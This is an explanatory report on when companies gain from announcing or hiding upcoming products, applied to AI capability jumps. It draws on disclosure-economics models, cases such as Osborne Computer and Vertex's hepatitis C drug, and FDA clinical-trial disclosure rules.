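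Nvidia's customers do not seem to have waited for its next chip. In March 2024 the company announced Blackwell, the successor to the Hopper chips that most AI companies were then buying. Its data-centre revenue kept rising before Blackwell shipped in volume, from $22.6 billion in the quarter ending in April to $26.3 billion in the next quarter and $30.8 billion in the one after. In May its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that demand for Blackwell and for the newest Hopper chip was well ahead of supply.

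Despite these figures, some of Nvidia's customers may have waited for the new chip. When a company can't make enough of a product, a customer who waits for the next one frees up a unit for someone else, so revenue need not fall. In the quarter to January 2025, Blackwell brought in $11 billion of the $35.6 billion data-centre total, and revenue from everything else in that business fell by about $6 billion. By then Blackwell was on sale, and customers were buying it instead of other products.

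In its first eight months of sales, Osborne Computer shipped 11,000 computers and built up orders for about 50,000 more. If dealers had heard about the Executive then, the company could have lost thousands of orders and still sold every computer it could build. By the spring of 1983, it had two factories, several competitors and no backlog to make up for lost orders.

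## When does a company gain more from silence than from an early announcement?

A company can lose money by announcing a better product early, because some buyers will put off purchases until it arrives. Keeping quiet can also lose it money, because investors and customers draw conclusions from silence. In the simplest economic model of disclosure, they assume the worst about a silent company, so no company can keep its information secret.

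### Why silence looks like bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981. Imagine many companies that each know the quality of their next product, scored from 0 to 100 with every score equally likely. Investors can't see the score, but they can check any score a company discloses, and disclosing costs nothing. They value each company at the score they expect its product to have.

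If every company kept quiet, investors would value them all at 50. A company with a product of quality 80 would gain 30 by disclosing it, and every other company above 50 would disclose too. Investors would then know that a silent company was between 0 and 50, and would value it at 25. Companies between 25 and 50 would then disclose, and the value of a silent company would fall to 12.5. Economists call this process unravelling, and it would continue until every company had disclosed except perhaps one at zero.

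Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that no outcome other than full disclosure can last. The average quality of a group of silent companies is always lower than that of its best member, so that member wants to speak. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, observed that most earlier theories also predicted full disclosure, as long as companies could make credible announcements.

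Companies plainly do keep secrets, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for them.

### A fixed cost of speaking

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In his model, a company that discloses bears a cost, c. This could be an auditor's fee, but the more interesting case is a proprietary cost, the harm to the company when rivals or customers act on what it discloses.

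A company with quality x now gets x − c if it speaks. If every company below x stays silent, investors value a silent one at x/2. A company does equally well either way when x − c = x/2, so x = 2c. When c is 20, companies below 40 stay silent, those above 40 speak, and a company at exactly 40 gets 20 either way. When c reaches 50, no company speaks.

Each extra point of disclosure cost raises the cut-off for announcing by two points. This is because the companies that newly fall silent are better than those already silent, which makes silence look less bad and leads a few more companies to choose it.

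Investors in this model are right on average, so companies as a group gain nothing by disclosing. When c is 20, 60% of companies disclose and lose 20 each, an average loss of 12 across all companies, while the average valuation stays at 50. Smith points out that a company would be better off if it could commit in advance never to disclose. But it would struggle to keep that promise once it had a product of quality 80. Disclosure may still benefit the public, since some of what a company loses by disclosing can be information that is useful to others.

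Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a later result of Verrecchia's that companies with more precise information have a lower cut-off for disclosure, because withholding it hurts them more. A company with only rough early test results therefore loses less by staying silent than one with final scores.

In Verrecchia's model, companies hide small improvements and reveal large ones. A company worth 90 will pay 20 to disclose its value, because investors would otherwise assume it is worth less than 40. If AI companies hide capability jumps, they are doing the opposite, and a fixed cost of disclosure can't explain why.

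### What it takes to hide a large improvement

A company will hide its best news only if the loss from announcing grows with the size of the improvement and, at some point, grows faster than the benefit. Suppose an announcement takes away 30% of the product's quality. A company at 100 loses twice as much as one at 50, but it still keeps 70 while the other keeps 35. Every company announces, because 70% of its quality is always more than the average quality of the companies below it.

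The result changes if the cost jumps. Say it is 15 for products of quality up to 80 and 60 for anything better, because at that point most customers stop buying the current product. More than one outcome is then possible:

- Every company above 30 speaks, and investors value a silent one at 15. A company just above 80 keeps only about 20 after paying the higher cost, but that still beats 15.
- Only companies between 60 and 80 speak. The silent ones are a mixture of mediocre and excellent companies, and investors value them at 45. A company at 100 would keep 40 if it spoke, so it stays silent.

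In the second outcome, mediocre companies also benefit from staying silent, because investors can't tell them apart from the excellent ones. A company at 50 would keep 35 if it spoke but gets 45 if it says nothing. Once investors expect strong companies to keep quiet, they penalize silence less. Smith reports that Alfred Wagenhofer found outcomes of this kind in 1990, in which companies disclose only moderate news. In that model, another party, such as a competitor, can harm the company and is more likely to do so after better news.

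Lost sales could cause this kind of jump in cost. Buyers wait only if the coming improvement is big enough, so at some point a slightly larger improvement can lead many more of them to put off buying.

However, this cost is limited. A company that earns $100 million a month from its current product and will replace it in two months can't lose more than about $200 million of those earnings, however good the replacement is. A jump worth billions would seem worth announcing anyway.

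Even a small loss of sales may justify silence, because the benefit of speaking early can be small too. If customers and investors will find out about a product in two months anyway, an early announcement gains the company only two months of their good opinion. The basic models leave this out because they give the company only one chance to speak. Smith mentions later work by Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer (2011), in which a company knows that public news is coming and there is some value in waiting for it. Lost sales therefore explain a few weeks of silence about a large jump better than a year of it.

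Other costs of announcing early have no such limit. A rival that learns how good the new product is may hurry its own, and officials who hear that it is dangerous may restrict its launch, as when the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Both reactions reduce what the company earns from the product, and both are probably more likely when the jump is larger.

### When there may be nothing to tell

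Unravelling also requires investors to know that a silent company has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even news whose release wouldn't affect their company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

Suppose there are 90 companies and disclosure is again free. Ten of them haven't tested their next product and can't prove that they haven't. Their products have an average quality of 50. The other 80 know their results, and the 20 that scored below 25 say nothing. Investors see 30 silent companies with an average quality of 25, so a company with a result of 24 does slightly better by staying silent than by disclosing. If 40 of the 90 companies had no results, the score below which companies stay silent would rise from 25 to 40.

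The cut-off in this model is always below the average for all companies, so a company with better than average news announces it. Dye's argument alone therefore explains why companies hide disappointing results, but not why they would hide a major success.

Silence is more useful when the audience is customers deciding whether to buy the current product. These customers would most like to hear that nothing better is coming. If companies could easily prove this, those without an upgrade coming would do so, and customers would conclude that any silent company had one. But customers have little reason to believe a denial, so companies with nothing coming stay silent too, and customers can't tell them apart from a company with an upgrade almost ready. A company that wants to preserve this confusion has to refuse to comment even when it has nothing to hide, since customers would notice if it answered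 only when no upgrade was coming.

Smith thinks disclosure costs explain silence better when managers clearly have the information. For example, companies redact details from contracts they have to file publicly, and executives on investor calls refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and dates even though they know the answers. The same reasoning applies to an AI company once outsiders know that its staff make daily use of a new model.

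Neither model accounts for how often managers volunteer bad news. Managers may do this because they want a reputation for frankness or fear shareholder lawsuits. The basic models leave out both motives because the managers in them care only about the current share price.

### One announcement, several audiences

News of a coming capability jump may please investors but make customers stop buying. Suppose the jump adds $10 billion to a company's value, and announcing it now would cost $300 million in sales. If the company is about to sell new shares equal to 5% of itself to investors who don't expect the jump, staying quiet means selling them for roughly $500 million too little, so it should announce. If it is selling only 1%, silence costs about $100 million and is the better choice, leaving aside what securities law requires. A company that isn't raising money has even less to gain from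 telling investors early.

In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) analysed a company that can't inform investors without also informing a rival. The company in their model signals through a financing contract, such as the terms of a loan, and not through a product announcement. Investors and the rival both use the contract to judge how well the company is doing. Earlier models focused on cases in which strong and weak companies choose different contracts, so observers can tell them apart. Gertner and colleagues found that in the reasonable outcomes, strong and weak companies often choose the same contract, and observers learn nothing from it.

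They also found that the reasonable outcomes are those that give the company the highest profits it could expect before learning its own news. A rough intuition is that investors who know nothing will undervalue the company in good times and overvalue it in bad times, and these errors cancel out, while profits lost to a well-informed rival don't.

A company can avoid part of the problem by choosing whom to tell. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, note that companies may give information privately to a limited group of investors, a choice that research on disclosure had neglected. A lender or large shareholder who promises to keep the news confidential can value the company properly while its customers go on buying, but only if nobody leaks the news.

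Rivals' reactions are harder to predict. For Smith, perhaps the most important condition is whether good news for the company is good or bad news for its rivals. If a company reveals great technical progress, competitors may scale back, which gives it another reason to speak. But if it reveals that customers want far more of something everyone can make, competitors will make more of it. An AI company that announces a capability jump does some of both, because it shows that it is ahead, which might discourage a rival, but also that the improvement is possible and that customers may soon expect it.

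A company worried about a potential competitor has to consider whether its news would encourage that competitor to enter the market. In a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, companies disclose when entry is cheap or the outlook is already good, because the competitor will probably enter anyway and disclosure at least pleases investors. They are more likely to keep quiet when entry is expensive or the outlook is poor, since good news could then persuade the competitor to enter.

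The predictions can flip when an assumption changes. In a 1993 paper by Darrough, a company that reveals it has lower costs benefits if it and its rival compete on how much they produce, because the rival then produces less. If they compete on price, the rival cuts its price, and the company does better by keeping quiet. Smith concludes that such models are difficult to test.

### Announcing early to slow a rival

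A company may want customers to wait if they would otherwise buy from someone else. Suppose news of a better product makes one buyer in five wait, whichever brand they were going to choose. A company with 80% of the market loses 16 sales out of every 100, and its rivals lose 4. A company with 10% of the market loses 2, and its rivals lose 18.

Large companies may avoid announcing products early because they would lose sales of their own products and because regulators might accuse them of trying to damage competitors. This is one reason to expect market leaders to announce less. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, 2004) reports these reasons from a 1988 study by Jehoshua Eliashberg and Thomas Robertson. In that study's survey of marketing managers, 51% reported announcing new products before introducing them, according to *Strategic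 Preannouncements of Innovations* (Bao, Dawid and Tellis).

A large company can still be the challenger in a particular market. Wu and colleagues cite IBM, whose announcement of a disk-drive system for mainframes flattened the sales of EMC, the market leader. They also cite a study in which about a quarter of early announcements were responses to a competitor's announcement or launch.

Customers' decisions to wait can have lasting effects when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models a market where users switch gradually from an old standard to a new one. The first to switch bear most of the inconvenience of incompatibility, so a better standard may never catch on. If it does, it strands the people who still use the old one, and users may switch too readily.

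An early announcement can decide whether the market moves to a new standard or stays with the old one. Every buyer who waits is one fewer user of the old standard and one more possible early user of the new one. Farrell and Saloner find that the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous. Buyers who waited may get a better product, but owners of the old one may find that fewer and fewer others use it.

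### Vaporware and launches without warning

A company that only wants to slow down a rival doesn't strictly need a product. People in the computer industry have used the word "vaporware" since the early 1980s for products that companies announce and then deliver very late or not at all. Vaporware isn't always dishonest, because companies change their plans. When Airbus announced a 555-seat airliner, Boeing responded with plans for a stretched 747 with sleeping berths. It then dropped that plane in favour of a smaller, much faster one, which it had also put on hold by 2004.

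Buyers have reason to doubt announcements that a company can make for nothing and that they can't check. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, treat preannouncements as this kind of "cheap talk". In their model, buyers can still learn something from preannouncements because the company cares about its reputation. An earlier paper by Choi and colleagues quotes the view that deliberate lies are very unlikely because a company known for them would suffer later. This argument is more convincing for a company that expects to be selling to the same customers in ten years than for one that may go bankrupt next year and so has less to lose.

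An early announcement can help competitors by letting them learn from the public's reaction. When Apple announced its Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer, it claimed that the device could read handwriting that its own user couldn't. This was untrue, and the press coverage showed that people cared more about wireless communication. Apple relabelled the device a "communications assistant" before launching it. Competitors planning their own handheld computers could have learned the same thing from the coverage without making Apple's mistake.

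In a model by Bao and colleagues, a company that announces a design can shift customers' tastes towards it, but is penalized if it later changes the design. A silent competitor can see what customers want after the announcement and design its product accordingly. When only one of two equally skilled companies announces, the silent one always ends up with the better market position and higher profits. The model concerns new kinds of product, where customers don't yet know what they want, and it would apply less well to a faster version of something familiar.

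A company can also learn from a competitor's announcement whether a market is worth entering. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) models an established company and a possible rival. Neither is sure whether a new product will sell, and each has a private estimate of the market. If the established company announces the product, the rival learns that it would face competition, which might deter it. But the rival may also infer that a well-informed company expects the product to make money.

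"Suddenware" is a product that a company launches without warning. Such a launch makes sense for an established company when its rival would find an early announcement more encouraging than threatening. By the time the rival sees the product on sale, it has lost months it could have spent developing its own.

### How often do announced dates slip?

Dranove and Gandal took the count of late software products in their DVD study from a 2001 paper by Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao. Wu and colleagues report that Bayus, Jain and Rao also found that large companies were less likely to be at least three months late.

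Wu and colleagues surveyed senior marketing managers at computer hardware, software and telecommunications companies about each company's latest product announcement in the previous two years. About 70% of the 113 products came out late, by an average of 9.3 weeks and at worst by a year. Only 16% of the managers they wrote to replied, and those with embarrassing delays may have been less willing to respond.

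In the survey by Wu and colleagues, companies more concerned about a new product taking sales from their existing ones had longer delays in launching it. Wu and colleagues had expected these companies to hurry, because customers who had heard about the new product would already be waiting for it, and they cited Osborne Computer as a warning. They suggest that as the launch approaches, managers become reluctant to replace a product that is selling well with one that might not.

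The survey can't prove that managers delayed for this reason, but it suggests that fear of lost sales may lead to delays as well as silence. A company may announce a product, see that customers keep buying the old one, and decide there is no rush. Products announced to counter a competitor were also later, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' view that some of these announcements are made before much of the product exists. Buyers have reason to trust a launch date less when it comes soon after a competitor's big announcement.

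### How share prices respond

Missing an announced release date can be expensive. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 companies that had missed deadlines for new products. News of the delay reduced their market value by 5.25% on average, or $119 million in 1991 dollars, as Wu and colleagues report. A company that never named a date can't lose money this way, although investors who privately expected the product may still be disappointed.

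Investors reward some early announcements. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals*, found that share prices rose after announcements containing evidence that would be hard to take back, but did not react to announcements that a company could easily reverse.

In a later study, described in emlyon's *Companies, when to fanfare in product announcements?*, two researchers collected 149 launch announcements for products that the companies had already mentioned publicly in the year before. For 78 of the products, the earlier news included something costly, such as a development budget. For the other 71, it was only vague. Share prices rose at the launch announcement when the earlier news had been vague, but didn't react when it had included something costly.

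These results are consistent with each other if investors respond to good news once, when they first believe it. A company then gets its gain whenever it gives convincing details, whether early or late. It loses little by waiting if it doesn't need money in the meantime.

The second study probably overstates the benefit of vagueness, though. All 149 products in its sample reached a launch announcement, so it can't show how investors treated companies that hinted at a product and then abandoned it.

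### Conditions for silence and for speaking

| | A company gains more from silence when | A company gains more from announcing early when |
|---|---|---|
| Current sales | Its own customers would do most of the waiting | Its rivals' customers would |
| Money | It has enough until the launch | It is about to sell shares or borrow |
| Rivals | They would copy the product or hurry their own | They would scale back or give up |
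| Proof | Outsiders couldn't check what it said | It can show evidence that is hard to fake |
| Launch date | The date may slip | The date is firm |
| Buyers' expectations | Buyers don't suspect an upgrade | Buyers are waiting for one already |
| Other users | Each customer can use the product alone | The product is more useful when others have it |

Both sides of this table can easily apply to the same company. A market leader that is raising money wants investors, but not customers, to know about its next product, so it has good reason to brief investors privately. A small challenger that is raising money can announce its product to everyone, because it has few sales to lose.

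The company that already sells the leading model has the most current sales to protect, and it may well be the first to have a better one. This is a problem for anyone who relies on companies to volunteer news of a capability jump.

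## What happened when drug companies had to disclose products in development?

Drug companies have much less choice than AI companies about when to reveal a product. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must first test it on people, and federal law requires it to list most of those trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, soon after they begin. Doctors, patients and competitors can therefore learn about a drug years before anyone can buy it. The industry's experience helps show whether early news stops customers buying, and what rivals do with that news.

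### What companies must publish, and when

The requirement comes from a 2007 law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. A more detailed regulation took effect on 18 January 2017, according to *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, a government summary. The rules cover controlled trials of drugs regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but not phase 1 trials, which are small, early studies that mainly test safety.

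The current text of *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016) requires a company to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. For a drug, the government publishes the entry within 30 days of receiving it. The entry lists the sponsor, the disease, the trial's design and size, the outcomes it will measure and the date when the company expects to finish collecting data on the main outcome. If the company stops the trial early, it has 30 days to update the entry and give a reason. Old versions stay online, so anyone can check whether the company has pushed back a date.

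A competitor can learn from this what the company is testing and roughly when it will finish, but not whether the drug works. The results are normally due a year after the company finishes collecting data on the main outcome. If the drug has never been approved, the company can delay submitting them by certifying that it is still developing the drug and may seek approval. The results are then due 30 days after the FDA approves the drug for the use studied, or 30 days after the company's application has been withdrawn for 210 days. Either way, the company must submit them within two years of certifying.

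Suppose a company finishes a trial on 1 March 2026. Its results are due by 1 March 2027, but if it certifies for a delay just before then, it can wait until about 1 March 2029. If the FDA approves the drug on 1 June 2027, the deadline moves up to 1 July 2027. The company can therefore withhold its results until the drug is on the market, unless development runs past the 2029 deadline.

An FDA rejection ends this delay if the company is seeking a new use for a drug already on sale, but not if the drug has never been approved. The rules are also more lenient for makers of medical devices. The government doesn't publish the registration for a trial of a new device until the FDA has approved or cleared the device, unless the company agrees to earlier publication.

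### Missed deadlines and missing fines

Many companies and researchers don't publish trial results on time. An internal analysis described by FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials past their deadline and very likely covered by the rules. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have submitted results that hadn't finished the website's quality checks, and some had public funding, so the figures don't measure secrecy by drug companies alone.

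Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. But two lawyers at Hogan Lovells, Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner, said that companies and researchers often don't know about the requirement or forget the deadline (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). They also recommend that clients who have applied for approval, or expect to soon, consider certifying for a delay.

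The maximum fine is $15,107 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $15,107 a day if the company hasn't corrected them 30 days after the FDA notifies it. These amounts come from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). A year of daily fines would total about $5.5 million, which a very successful drug can earn in a day or two.

The FDA rarely fines companies for breaking these disclosure rules. Its enforcement list, on *FDA's ClinicalTrials.gov* page, showed eight notices of noncompliance and no fines from April 2021 to mid-2026. In October, it sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Most trials have results anyway, which suggests that fear of fines isn't the only reason companies comply. But a company with a strong reason to hide something has had little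 to fear from the FDA.

If Makary is right about their motives, these companies are hiding failures rather than the drug industry's equivalent of a capability jump. The basic models of disclosure predict that companies will hide failures.

### Hepatitis C patients who waited

Vertex, an American drug company, lost most sales of its best-selling drug before the drugs that replaced it went on sale. In May 2011, the FDA approved Incivek, Vertex's pill for hepatitis C, a virus that can slowly destroy the liver. Patients had to take it with the drug ribavirin and injections of interferon, which often causes flu-like symptoms and depression. In November 2011, Gilead agreed to pay about $11 billion for Pharmasset, whose drug sofosbuvir had cured a small group of patients without interferon.

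Incivek's sales peaked that quarter. The figures below come from Vertex's accounts, and those marked "about" can be calculated from its totals and reported percentage changes.

| Quarter | Incivek sales, $ million | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2011 | about 420 | |
| October–December 2011 | 457 | about +9% |
| January–March 2012 | about 355 | about −22% |
| April–June 2012 | about 330 | about −7% |
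| July–September 2012 | 254 | about −23% |
| October–December 2012 | 223 | −12% |
| January–March 2013 | about 205 | about −8% |
| April–June 2013 | 156 | about −24% |
| July–September 2013 | 86 | −45% |
| October–December 2013 | about 19 | about −77% |

Sofosbuvir went on sale as Sovaldi in December 2013, according to Gilead (2014). Incivek's quarterly sales had already fallen 81% from their peak by September 2013, before sofosbuvir could have taken any sales from it. News of the coming drug might explain the fall.

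In July 2012, Vertex cut its forecast of that year's sales of Incivek, its hepatitis C drug, from $1.5–1.7 billion to $1.1–1.25 billion. According to BioCentury's *Vertex swings to loss on plummeting Incivek sales*, the company blamed the growing number of hepatitis C trials, as well as doctors and patients who were waiting for all-pill treatments. Doctors called holding patients back in this way "warehousing".

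Like Tim Cook's remark about a pause in iPhone purchases, this was a company's explanation for its own bad news. Two doctors told BioCentury that Incivek's tendency to cause anaemia and insurers' preference for a competing drug had also reduced sales (*Incivek's anemic sales*, 2012). The FDA had approved the competing drug, Merck's Victrelis, in the same month as Incivek, and patients also took it with interferon.

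There are at least two more explanations. Doctors had earlier held patients back for Incivek itself, so its first few quarters of sales probably included a backlog. Sales would have dropped once those patients had been treated, even with nothing better on the way. And some patients who turned down Incivek got one of the new drugs in a trial instead of waiting.

The timing of the fall helps to separate these explanations. If a backlog were the cause, sales would fall steeply at first and then level off. This fits 2012 quite well, but in 2013 sales fell faster each quarter. Anaemia can't easily explain the faster fall either, because it was a known side effect from the start. In December 2012 the FDA added its strongest warning to Incivek's label because some patients had died after severe skin reactions. The warning may have hurt sales in 2013, but they fell by only about 8% in the first quarter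 after it.

The explanation that patients were waiting for new drugs fits 2013 better. Gilead applied for approval of sofosbuvir in April, and each month that passed shortened the wait. In its *2013 Q3 10-Q* (2013), a quarterly report to investors, Vertex attributed the further decline it expected to weaker demand for current treatments, the coming competitors and its own decision to cut back on promoting Incivek. Vertex made that decision in late October, so it can't have caused the earlier falls, but it makes the fourth-quarter figure hard to interpret.

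Sales outside the United States show that news of a better drug doesn't always stop a product's sales from growing, at least while the product is still reaching new markets. Janssen sold Vertex's drug Incivek in Europe as Incivo and paid Vertex royalties on its sales. These royalties rose from $80.8 million in the first nine months of 2012 to $104.1 million in the same months of 2013, while Vertex's own sales of Incivek fell by more than half. European doctors could read the same news about sofosbuvir, but Incivo was newer in Europe, where it was approved in September 2011, and more countries may have begun paying for it. Even so, royalties fell to $21 million in the third quarter of 2013, about half the average of the previous two quarters.

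Waiting probably explains a large part of the decline in 2013 and an uncertain part of the decline in 2012. Sales figures don't show whether a patient was waiting, had switched to Victrelis or had joined a trial. To measure waiting properly, a researcher would have to follow individual patients and record why they or their doctors put off treatment.

### Did waiting help the patients?

Waiting made sense for many patients because hepatitis C usually takes decades to cause serious liver damage, and a delay of a year or two is short compared with the benefit of a cure that can last for life. In the main trials on previously untreated patients, Incivek cured about 79% with 24 or 48 weeks of interferon, while sofosbuvir, taken with interferon and ribavirin, cured about 90% in 12 weeks. In October 2014 the FDA approved Harvoni, a single daily pill containing sofosbuvir, which let most patients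 with the most common type of the virus avoid interferon.

Waiting was riskier for patients whose livers were already badly scarred, because they could develop liver failure or cancer. Nobody in 2012 could be sure that the new drugs would work or when they would arrive. That year, the liver specialists Andrew Aronsohn and Donald Jensen argued in the journal Hepatology for "informed deferral", meaning that patients should understand what they are choosing when they put off treatment.

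Some patients who waited couldn't get the new drug straight away. Sovaldi cost $84,000 for a 12-week course, and many state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, at first paid for it only if a patient had serious liver damage. A patient who put off Incivek because their disease was mild could then have been refused coverage for Sovaldi for the same reason.

Patients also needed to know about sofosbuvir to make this choice. If Gilead had kept its results secret until launch, Vertex would have sold more Incivek, and some people would have gone through months of interferon they could have avoided.

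### Whose announcement was it?

Most of the damaging news came from another company, so this wasn't quite an Osborne effect. Gilead had no hepatitis C pill on the market, so it benefited when patients waited. Vertex had said publicly that it was developing an all-pill treatment too, but it was further behind. Janssen had more of a conflict, because it was selling Incivo while seeking approval for simeprevir, which would also compete with Incivo.

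A patient needs only one cure, so Vertex probably lost a sale for good each time someone waited for sofosbuvir. Vertex's *Form 8-K* (2013) lists $133.2 million in charges over 2012 for Incivek that the company might never sell. In October 2013, Vertex announced that it would cut about 370 jobs, 15% of its workforce. But it had ended 2012 with $1.32 billion in cash and had a fast-growing drug for cystic fibrosis, so unlike Osborne Computer, it could survive losing its main product.

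Vertex's losses are poor evidence against compulsory registration. The registry would have shown doctors that sofosbuvir was in trials, but not how well it worked. Doctors learned that from results Pharmasset and Gilead chose to present at conferences and publish in journals, long before any legal deadline. Gilead would have had good reason to share those results even with no disclosure law.

### What rivals do with the news

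A company that learns of a competitor's failed trial might keep developing its own drug, which would be worth more with one fewer competitor if it worked. But if both drugs work in a similar way, the failure also makes the company's own drug look less promising, so it might drop it.

Suppose two companies are developing drugs that act on the same protein. The approach has an even chance of working, and if it does, each drug has a 60% chance of succeeding. The second company's drug therefore has a 30% chance of success. If its final trial costs $100 million and a successful drug is worth $400 million, the trial has an expected payoff of $120 million, so the company should run it. If the first drug then fails, the second drug's chance of success drops to about 17%, and the expected payoff falls to $69 million. The company should then stop, even if losing a competitor raises the value of a successful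 drug to $500 million, but it should carry on if the value rises to $600 million.

In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), Joshua Krieger tested which reaction is stronger. He used a difference-in-differences method to compare how often companies dropped projects after a competitor abandoned a similar one with how often they dropped projects without such news. Companies reacted most when the failed drug was for the same disease and used the same technology, becoming more than twice as likely to end their own project. The lesson about the technology outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor.

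So disclosing failures does reduce investment in some drugs, but much of that investment would probably have been wasted. Stopping also spares patients a trial of a drug that is unlikely to help them. In the example, though, the abandoned drug had about a one-in-six chance of working, and if it would have worked, patients lose a useful treatment. Krieger's data show that companies quit, but not how often quitting was the right decision.

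Public results could also discourage companies from being the first to research a new approach. If a company can learn from a competitor's results without doing the research itself, each may prefer to wait, and the research may start later than it should. Patents reduce this problem by rewarding the company that succeeds first, and the permitted delay in publishing results reduces it further.

These findings are about bad news, whereas an AI company with a capability jump has good news. Krieger's result suggests that companies pay close attention to what a competitor's news teaches them about the technology. A capability jump would teach rivals something encouraging, so disclosing it could lead them to invest more.

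### What companies left out about rejections

When the FDA decides that a drug isn't ready for approval, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. The agency created these letters in *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) to replace its "approvable" and "not approvable" letters. For years it kept complete response letters confidential, so the public usually knew only what the company chose to say about them.

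In a 2015 paper in the BMJ, a medical journal, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of the FDA's rejection letters with the companies' announcements. The letters dated from August 2008 to June 2013, and the researchers had access to them through the FDA. In 24 of the 61 cases, the company told the public none of the FDA's reasons for turning the drug down. It issued no press release in 11 of those cases, and in the other 13 its press release left the reasons out.

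The press releases included only 93 of the 687 separate statements in the letters, or 14%. That figure may overstate how secretive the companies were, because a letter can list many minor problems that few readers would care about. The serious omissions are more revealing. The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and companies disclosed 19 of those requests. Seven letters reported higher death rates among people taking the drug, but only one of the seven press releases mentioned this.

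Companies rarely stayed completely silent when the FDA turned down a drug. Most announced the decision but left out some of the reasons. A rule that requires an AI company to announce a model, but lets it choose which test results to include, could lead to similarly incomplete announcements.

The FDA began publishing its rejection letters in July 2025. It started with more than 200 for drugs it had since approved, with trade secrets blacked out. In September it added 89 recent letters, including some for drugs it hadn't approved, and said it would release new ones promptly after sending them. Investors can now check a company's account of a rejection against the FDA's, which should make misleading omissions riskier. Companies may also write franker press releases when they know the letter is about to come out.

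### Keeping an application secret

Under its rules, the FDA also doesn't disclose that an application for a new drug exists until it approves the drug, unless that is already public. Many companies announce their applications because investors want to know. A company that would rather not can usually wait until approval, but the FDA may reveal the application under its new policy on letters if it rejects the drug.

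The European Medicines Agency, which reviews drugs for the European Union, instead publishes a monthly list of new medicines under evaluation, with the active ingredient and the type of disease each one treats. The FDA's confidentiality therefore gives little protection to a company that applies to both agencies, since anyone can check the European list.

The two agencies show that a regulator can review a product thoroughly whether or not it tells the public that the product exists. The European list lets competitors see that a drug is under review without giving them the company's manufacturing details or full trial results, so the company avoids much of the competitive harm of disclosure. Knowing that a drug is under review may still be enough to make doctors wait for it, especially if they have already seen good trial results.

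### How far the comparison goes

Drugs take years to develop, and the disclosure deadlines suit that pace. OpenAI launched Astra 28 days after its first finding about Astra's cyber capabilities. Under the timetable for drug trials, it could have waited three weeks to register its tests and published the scores a month after launch. The public would have learned that Astra existed about a week before launch, without knowing how good it was. A rule for AI would need deadlines measured in days, or a trigger much earlier in development.

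Patents also make disclosure less harmful to a drug company. It has normally applied for a patent before the large trials begin, so a competitor that reads about the drug can't simply copy it. AI companies depend more on keeping their methods secret. A test score reveals much less than a description of how a company trained the model, but rivals can still learn from the score what is possible, and no patent stops them from trying to match it.

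A drug company can't sell a new drug without FDA approval, so it has to give the agency its evidence. The wait for a decision gives patients some idea of when the drug might arrive. Gilead applied for approval of sofosbuvir in April 2013 and received it in December, so doctors knew for about eight months that the FDA was considering the drug. American AI developers can release a model without official approval, so outsiders who hear about a new model have no review period to help them estimate its release date.

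The FDA can also check what companies tell it, because it receives detailed data on individual patients and can inspect trial sites and drug factories. Lurie and colleagues could show what the press releases left out because the FDA had already examined the evidence and recorded its objections. An AI regulator that received only a company's summary of its tests would have no such record to compare with the company's announcement.

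## Do AI customers hold back when a stronger model is expected?

Most AI customers pay for a model by the month or by usage and can switch when a better one arrives, unlike hepatitis C patients, who needed only one cure. Customers who wait go without the current model in the meantime and often gain nothing.

### The arithmetic of renting

Suppose a business pays $80 a month for a model that is worth $100 a month to it, and a better model will come out in t months. If the business starts now, it gains $20 a month until then and can switch on launch day. If it waits, it gives up those 20t dollars and is no better placed on launch day, however good the new model is.

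That changes if getting started costs something. The business may have to write and test instructions for the model, connect it to company files and train staff to use it. Suppose this costs $100 and none of the work carries over to the next model. A business that starts now will have gained 20t − 100 by launch day. This is negative if the new model is less than five months away, so a new customer who plans to switch on launch day should wait. In general, such a customer should wait if the number of months until launch is less than the wasted set-up cost divided by the monthly gain.

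Existing users have already paid the $100 and can't get it back by stopping, so they keep renting until the new model arrives. News of a better model should therefore hold back only new customers and new projects, such as an existing customer's plan to use the model in another department.

The five-month limit shrinks if the assumptions change. If $60 of the set-up work carries over to the next model, the business wastes only $40 and should wait no more than two months. If the current model is worth $180 a month to it, it recovers the $100 in the first month.

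How much of a customer's work carries over to the next model depends on the kind of work. A security review of the vendor will mostly serve for its next model too, and so will a connection to company data that uses a common standard. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, describes one such standard, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. Fine-tuning means training a model further on the customer's own examples, and the customer has to repeat it for each new model. A business about to spend heavily on fine-tuning therefore has good reason to ask which models are coming.

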